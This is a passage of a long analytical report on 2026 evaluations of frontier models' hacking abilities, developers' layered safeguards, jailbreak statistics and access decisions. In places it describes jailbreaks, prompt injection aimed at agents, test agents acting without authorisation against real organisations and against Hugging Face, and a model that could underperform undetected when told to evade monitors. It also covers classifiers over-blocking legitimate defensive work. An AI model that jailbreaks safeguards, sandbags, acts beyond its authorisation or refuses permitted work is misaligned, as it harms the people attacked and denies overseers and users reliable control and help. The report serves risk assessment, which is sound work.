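
Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it, and an exploit that works with protections off may fail on an ordinary computer. A perfect score may also be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of control it counts as success, so a model that scored 65% might have solved every solvable task.

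OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Once a flaw is public, its description, the fix and sometimes a working exploit are on the internet. A model may have memorised them, so a perfect score could partly reflect memory instead of skill.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still ran its own code much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text to do it. This result is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, although 20 flaws in one program are a narrow sample.

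During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. This makes the benchmark less exact, because the model's success relied partly on flaws it had not been given. Epoch AI suspects that something similar inflates scores on CyberGym, where a model can crash a program through a different flaw from the one described. For risk assessment, a model that finds an unexpected flaw is more worrying than one that uses the expected flaw.

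Anthropic has a benchmark of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview successfully attacked every contract it tried. Public records of those thefts may have been in its training data and helped it here too. In separate tests, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often wrote exploits that could run any code, which earlier Anthropic models rarely did.

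Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so the lead may not apply to finding them. The best models had already nearly mastered every public benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

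### Simulated networks

A cyber range is closer to a whole intrusion because the model has to move between computers, using what it learns on one to enter the next. AISI has published results for three ranges.

| Range | What AISI set up | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April; a newer version finished 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 in May |
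| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | The newer Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted route through it | GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 attempts; GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that ran to completion; GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

The Last Ones begins after the attacker has entered the network, as if the hospital's attackers already controlled the receptionist's computer. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over the rest of the network. The range has no security staff, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

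The number of steps completed shows progress that a pass-or-fail result would miss. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. On Cooling Tower, the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems before it reached the industrial ones. AISI therefore warned that this failure was not good evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

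Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If a model finishes three out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65%. For six out of ten, the range is about 26 to 88%. The two scores on The Last Ones are therefore not enough to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better, though it probably was, since it also finished Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the stronger version in April, so AISI's first results understated what the partners' model could do.

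Zero Energy is AISI's newest and hardest range. The institute spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved the range. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

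The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and its machines run automated security software. The model starts with a computer that has common hacking tools but no password for the company's systems. It succeeds if it gets the stored form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them.

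Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Both models ran experiments on the network's defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

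A mistake in the range's router made the test easier than AISI had intended. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they did not have to break into the outward-facing machines first. The Zero Energy results are therefore strong evidence about what these models can do inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get into one. Mathur says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test models starting both outside and inside the network.

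The network also differed from most real ones. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. The network had no cloud services, no employees using it and none of the forgotten old software that real companies accumulate. Some of these differences may have made the attack harder, because careless employees and forgotten software would have given the models more ways to attack.

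### Current and hardened software

A more demanding test is to give the model up-to-date software and a goal, and let it find a way to reach that goal. Nobody knows in advance whether the model can succeed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, does this in its FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses real software and devices. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

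| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels don't reliably show how hard a challenge is for these models. The flaws Astra found are easier to judge. It found a zero-day in a widely used database program and wrote an exploit that could run commands on the server and access its data. It also took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer.

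OpenAI's own experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. Either result would be valuable to a spy service or a spyware vendor.

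Irregular, however, said that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time or better tools. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the products, give the number of failed attempts or explain how much the experts guided the model. The amount of guidance matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold is about what a model can do without human help. The trial shows that Astra can contribute to a very difficult attack, but not how often it could complete one alone.

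Evidence from defenders helps to show whether such abilities matter outside a test. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies to find flaws in their own software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

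The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that explanation. Its developers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. However, curl is unusually well checked, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on the neglected software on a hospital's network.

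### People with and without AI

None of these tests measures uplift directly, because they leave out the person using the model. A direct test would randomly divide people of similar skill into two groups, give both the same hacking task, and let only one group use the model. The testers could then compare how many people in each group finished, how long they took, and how much of the task the rest completed. They could also repeat the test with beginners and professionals separately to see who gained more from the model.

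How much a model helps an expert could differ greatly from the model's own score. A model that always fails at the last step might be very useful to an expert who can do that step himself. If the expert could have finished the whole task anyway, even a model that can finish it might do little more than save him time.

The 2026 results for Mythos Preview and Astra mostly come from models working alone. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy. This is a serious gap because developers want to know what a release adds to attackers' abilities. Murray and colleagues had to rely instead on experts' guesses about how benchmark scores would affect attackers' success.

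Human trials are difficult to run well. Suppose 40 beginners attempt a task, and one of the 20 without AI finishes it, compared with six of the 20 with AI. The success rate is six times higher with AI, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time even if the model made no difference. A larger trial would be more reliable but would cost more, and the developer might have a better model before the trial ended. Volunteers also have less time than a criminal group and less reason to persist.

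A beginner with an unrestricted copy of Astra already set up would need little skill to start the attack that AISI tested. A trial would be more informative if it also measured whether beginners could get access to such a model, set up the software around it and recognise when the model had gone wrong.

### Choices that change a score

The amount of text a model can process strongly affects how well it does. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens when it measured task length, so that it could compare new results with old ones. In its cyber ranges it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the longest narrow tasks under the lower limit but solved it every time without a limit. Tests with a low limit are therefore useful for measuring trends, but they are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

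A reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts it covers. AISI usually reports the share of individual attempts that succeed, while OpenAI has reported whether a model solved each of the company's own ranges at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The 56% figure is more relevant to someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on his own computer, who can fail 15 times without consequence. An intruder in a live network may get caught on the first failure, so the 5% figure is more relevant there.

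The tools and instructions given to a model also affect its results. AISI used simple scaffolding for its narrow tasks, and says better scaffolding or a human guide could improve results on Zero Energy. The US Department of Energy offers a testing system, Stormbreaker, that lets users change one element at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect.

Testers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off Astra's protections against hacking requests. OpenAI's published results for Astra reflect the access it gives vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, not ordinary customers' access. Testing without the ordinary safeguards is the right choice for measuring ability, because attackers may get around safeguards or steal the model, but it overstates what most people could do with an ordinary account.

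Internet access helps attackers, but allowing it in a test is risky. AISI used to give agents internet access so that they had the tools a real attacker would have. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and it paused its most dangerous hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had added live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access, and could resume most of its testing. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models could not look up information or download tools as a real attacker could.

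A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. This does not show that Astra would do so without such instructions, and its high hacking scores give little reason to suspect that it held back. The finding matters more for a future model that appears safe because it scores badly.

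### Which results outsiders have checked

AISI's results are the strongest outside evidence on Astra and Mythos Preview because a government body designed and ran the tests and published the failures as well as the successes. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI concluded that results on the Zero Energy test support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Other researchers cannot easily repeat the test because they would need access to the range and to models without their usual safeguards.

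Irregular is also separate from the developers, but it worked with OpenAI to test Astra. Its benchmark, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can carry out long attacks that require it to plan and recover from mistakes. The results allow some comparison between companies. Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%, while Anthropic reported 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI in June, before it tested Astra, that different developers' scores on this benchmark were comparable.

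Outsiders can examine full ExploitBench records for many older models, but OpenAI ran Astra's test itself. The replacement set of 20 flaws and the expert trials are also OpenAI's own work. OpenAI is reporting the two zero-days from the replacement set to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that the flaws are real but not how often Astra failed or how much help it had.

### From a score to a real attack

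AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of what the models can do, since more money, better scaffolding or a skilled operator would probably improve the results. But the success rate in real attacks could be lower, because a real attacker has to obtain the model without its safeguards, get into the network, avoid its defenders and then do something useful with the access.

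The most important omission is human defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to investigate an alarm or disconnect a machine. The NCSC warned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's results give some support for that caution. Astra improved greatly on Sol in most areas, but it scored 52% for evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%.

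Not every organisation has a team defending its network, however. A small clinic may have nobody watching overnight, and the fastest attack on Zero Energy would have fitted into one night. For the clinic, a test without defenders may be fairly realistic. The NCSC also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. According to Help Net Security, it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own.

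Even if most attacks fail, low costs could make them worthwhile. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a company's network and then a 40% chance of finishing before anyone stops him, so 12% of his attempts succeed. If each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, he spends an average of $1,400 per success. A single ransom could pay for hundreds of failures. The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of servers and the risk of arrest.

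Tests on well-protected systems may also miss the most common danger, since most attackers still use known flaws. A model could fail all of Irregular's elite challenges and still break into thousands of organisations that had not installed old updates. Such tests are more relevant to the spy services and spyware vendors that need to get past good defences.

Tests without safeguards can show hacking abilities that attackers can't yet use, but this gap may not last. The NCSC expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

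## Safeguards against misuse and the evidence that they hold

An attacker with an ordinary account on a closed model can't freely use the abilities that these tests measure. Developers layer several safeguards because any one of them will sometimes fail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth" and says that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that bypass a model's safeguards.

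### The layers

If a member of the gang attacking the hospital asks a model to write ransomware, the model will probably refuse, because developers train it to turn down harmful requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI also trained Astra in simulated tasks to avoid harmful actions as an agent, in addition to harmful answers.

If the model starts to help anyway, it may be stopped by a classifier, an automated system that sorts text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns hacking. It passes suspicious conversations to a slower model, which blocks any answer it judges to break OpenAI's rules. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the activity inside Astra while it writes. If that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the reply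 until a separate check is complete.

Developers also judge users by what they do over time. When an account looks risky, OpenAI can make Astra refuse most requests that could serve either attack or defence. It can also monitor the account more closely, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or ban them. When people use Astra through another company's app, that company can label each of its customers so that OpenAI can act against one without cutting off the rest.

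Investigators use what they learn from banned accounts to improve the other layers. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic, after studying its 832 banned accounts, adjusted its classifiers to detect the behaviour of the riskiest users. The company also shares technical indicators and attackers' methods with governments and other firms. In June 2026 it promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to send the government its threat reports before publishing them.

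| Layer | Attackers it mainly stops | Attackers it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Beginners who ask openly | People with a convincing innocent reason |
| Classifiers | People who persuade the model to help but still make recognisably harmful requests | People who spread an attack over many ordinary-looking requests |
| Stricter treatment of risky accounts | Persistent users with a suspicious record | People with new or hijacked accounts |
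| Identity checks and trusted access | Anonymous criminals | Spies with front companies, and dishonest employees of vetted firms |
| Investigation and bans | Groups running long campaigns | People who finish quickly or return under another name |
| Sharing intelligence | Groups that reuse servers or malware | Groups that change both for each attack |

None of these layers affects an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, and a stolen key makes an attacker look like a paying customer. Attackers can also avoid the account checks by planting instructions in a document for a victim's AI agent to read, and the developer then relies mostly on the model to ignore those instructions. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23%.

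A ban that takes days can still end a long spying campaign, but an attack that lasts one night has to be blocked while it is happening. Anthropic spent ten days tracing GTG-1002 and banning its accounts, whereas the fastest successful run on the UK institute's Zero Energy range took about five hours.

### Telling a software maker from a burglar

The company that makes a hospital's appointment portal might ask a model to find flaws in the portal's code so that it can fix them. A criminal with a copy of the code might make the same request in the same words, and the correct answer would be the same. The model's developer therefore cannot tell the two apart from the request alone, and needs to know who is asking and whether they have permission.

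Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests to its Fable 5 model into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
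| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading security logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could hide from their security software. Anthropic blocks it because it thinks attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do. Most of the banned users in Anthropic's own sample wanted this kind of help, which supports that choice.

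The portal maker's request could fall into either dual-use category, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Anthropic wants to allow searches that many other models could do, because blocking them would deprive defenders of help without stopping attackers. As other companies' models improve, the boundary between the categories moves, so Anthropic has to keep checking what those models can do.

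### What false alarms cost

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin catches more attackers, but honest users outnumber them so heavily that most blocked requests may be legitimate.

Suppose a model receives a million security-related requests a week, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would block 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. If the developer made the classifier stricter, so that it caught 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocked 5% of the others, it would block 40 more malicious requests and about 30,000 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile if each malicious request might lead to a serious attack, but it would drive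 many defenders to other models.

In OpenAI's tests, its ordinary safeguards restricted defensive work. With them on, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (one that demonstrates a flaw is real). With the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On tasks that imitated an attacker to test defences, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. A hospital's security worker without this access may therefore struggle to find out which of many flaws an intruder could use.

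Getting access for dual-use security work takes time. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Anthropic's coding agent blocked his security work and the company approved him a few days after he applied. Attackers began exploiting the PaperCut flaws four days after the flaws became public, so a defender who applied on the day of disclosure might have received access only as the attacks started.

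False alarms also affect people who don't work in security. After Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's classifiers in June, the classifiers blocked more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI also acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

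### How trusted-access programmes vet users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, through which defenders apply for trusted access, has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Two days |
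| Red Team Access | Organisations, usually for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing | Also evidence of expertise, such as a professional accreditation, and staff background checks | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, usually for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government | None |

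No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Most members must also let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can look for misuse.

The programme also protects against stolen access. Members must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys. A thief like GTG-50020, who stole a testing vendor's keys, would have less time to use them.

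These checks establish who applicants are and what work they have done, but not what they will do later. One of the undergraduates in GTG-10007 had interned at a security company, so an attacker's credentials can be genuine. A spy service could also set up a front company, though it would need to give it a convincing history.

OpenAI's threat model includes hijacked accounts of trusted users, and individuals must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking. But it succeeded at proof-of-concept exploits 92% of the time, so a hijacked Daybreak Blue account could still be very useful to a criminal.

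### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, so the improvement is too large to be chance. OpenAI tested both models without classifiers or other outside safeguards, so the figures measure only the models' own refusals, which are the first layer of protection.

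The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra had not learned to recognise that attacker's work. Astra still refused a smaller share of jailbreaks on hacking than on the other subjects. In the four tests on biology and violence, it refused between 94.7% and 98.3%.

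An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.915ⁿ.

| Attempts | Astra: at least one success | GPT-5.6 Sol: at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 83% | More than 99.9% |

Attempts are independent if the result of one gives no information about the next, which is unlikely to be true here. If Astra refuses a request because it detects the trick, it will probably refuse a slightly reworded version too, so ten similar attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, and a prompt that works once may keep working. OpenAI also tests Astra against automated attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it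 resists every attempt.

Classifiers and account bans make misuse less likely to succeed. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers that Astra would otherwise give, and its mistakes are unrelated to Astra's. Each attempt then succeeds 0.85% of the time. An attacker still has about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only an 8% chance if OpenAI bans the account after ten attempts. On average, the attacker would need about 12 accounts to succeed once.

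The layers may fail together if the same disguised request gets past both the model and the classifier. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make this less likely. Getting past the safeguards once rarely completes an attack, because an intruder needs help with many steps. The most dangerous jailbreaks are therefore universal ones, which work unmodified on many kinds of forbidden request.

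### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. According to Digital Watch, the jailbreak got the model to answer every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. Digital Today reports that the testing took about six hours. Few criminals have the institute's expertise, but six hours of work would hardly deter a spy service. In February 2026 the institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

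OpenAI has since strengthened Astra's refusals and added the classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity. Four private firms then tried to jailbreak Astra, with more information about why their attempts failed than an ordinary user would get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI also considered how much it weakened the model's hacking ability.

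OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its staff had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. Even so, the four firms' failure is better evidence that serious jailbreaks are hard to find than that none remain.

In June, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government placed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for 18 days. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It says its new classifier blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

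Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Center has no product to sell, but its judgement reached the public through Anthropic, without the test results.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is low enough

Developers cannot show that their safeguards never fail, so they have to argue that the failures will cause little harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out one way to do this for a hypothetical developer. Testers try to evade the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort this takes. It then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many people that effort would deter. The developer repeats the process after release, so the estimate changes as new threats appear.

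Suppose 500 criminals would each cause $200,000 of extra harm a year with an unrestricted model, for a total of $100 million. If a jailbreak takes weeks of expert effort, perhaps only 5% of them would persist, and the harm would fall to $5 million a year. If someone then published an easy jailbreak that 60% of the criminals could use, harm would rise to a rate of $60 million a year, or about $1.2 million for each week it kept working. The argument that safeguards limit harm therefore depends on how quickly the developer repairs them as well as on how strong they are at release.

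This reasoning is more convincing for ordinary crime than for the disasters that OpenAI used to plan Astra's safeguards: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. One determined group could cause any of these. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, which is within the budget that RAND's scale gives a well-known criminal group. The estimate leaves out some of the computing, and real attackers would have to keep replacing banned accounts, but a leading state could afford much more.

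Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI said it had concluded that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its Safety Advisory Group and leaders based that conclusion on an internal report containing details that OpenAI considers too useful to attackers to publish. Keeping those details secret is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking OpenAI's estimates of how much effort an attacker would need and how many attackers would give up.

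A universal jailbreak that left Astra's hacking ability intact would be strong evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. So would signs that banned attackers regularly return within hours, or that vetted accounts have taken part in real attacks. Less serious failures are harder to interpret, so Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, on which each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The rating depends on:

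- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily attackers can find it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that revealed it today would score 0 because every scanner can detect it.

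The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but a low score doesn't mean that the safeguard worked. The Amazon researchers got past a barrier that Anthropic had meant to hold. Weaker models could also have given the help they obtained, but Anthropic was right to fix the weakness because it might have let through something worse.

The real attacks in the 2026 cases from Anthropic and CrowdStrike mostly involved older or less capable models. This is some evidence that the newest safeguards work, though cost and restricted access may also explain it.

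## How developers weigh release against misuse

Safeguards limit what people can do with a model, but a developer also chooses who gets it. The developer has five main options.

| Option | Who gets the hacking abilities | What the developer can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Every customer | It can close accounts or add limits |
| Release with safeguards | Every customer gets the model, but the developer blocks dangerous requests | It can tighten or loosen the safeguards |
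| Vetted users only | Organisations the developer has approved | It can end their access, but they keep any exploits they have written |
| No release | The developer's own staff | Nobody outside has access to lose, though staff or the model itself could still do harm |
| Published weights | Anyone with powerful enough computers | Almost nothing, because copies keep circulating |

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly combined the second and third options, releasing a restricted version of a model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted defenders.

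### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, among the launch partners. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to keep people from using such a model to cause severe harm.

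On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It repeated that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards for a public release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Outside testers had already been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks, so Anthropic was presumably waiting for their results, but outsiders could not see why it had changed its mind.

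Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and those safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, because of the jailbreak Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

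Mythos 5 came back first, for a set of government-approved American organisations. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic added the classifier described in the previous section. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement "a fragile truce". The order showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours.

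Access has widened since then. In November, seven months after restricting a weaker version of Mythos to about 50 organisations, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer hacking-related requests than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, and only for the tasks it allows.

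### OpenAI's Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test for which OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, paused some training for two weeks, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. These measures delayed Astra's release by a few weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

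On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to ordinary customers with safeguards and gave a small group of "alpha testers" access to its full hacking abilities. Fortune reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through its Daybreak Blue programme once it had seen how the first group used the model.

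OpenAI justified the broad release mainly by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted jailbreaks better, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal that it was doing something wrong. The comparison is useful evidence that the safeguards had improved, but Astra was also much better at hacking, so a smaller share of failures could still cause more harm.

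In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had trained specifically to find flaws and write exploits. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave it to a few customers in Daybreak Red, the programme for people who simulate attacks, because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI planned to give the rest of Daybreak Red access within weeks.

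OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, of which 588 were previously unknown. In July, a similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits. The Linux exploits give full control of a computer only to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, which an intruder often has after stealing a password.

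### Google and Meta

Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of September. According to Shao, its Fairwind Program has since begun to give vetted defenders a version without limits on hacking. Google had previously promoted a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code repeatedly, so the program moved it closer to its rivals' approach.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Three days later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times. Astra and Muse Glimmer are not direct equivalents. Because anyone can download Muse Glimmer's weights, Meta can't withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

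### The defender's window

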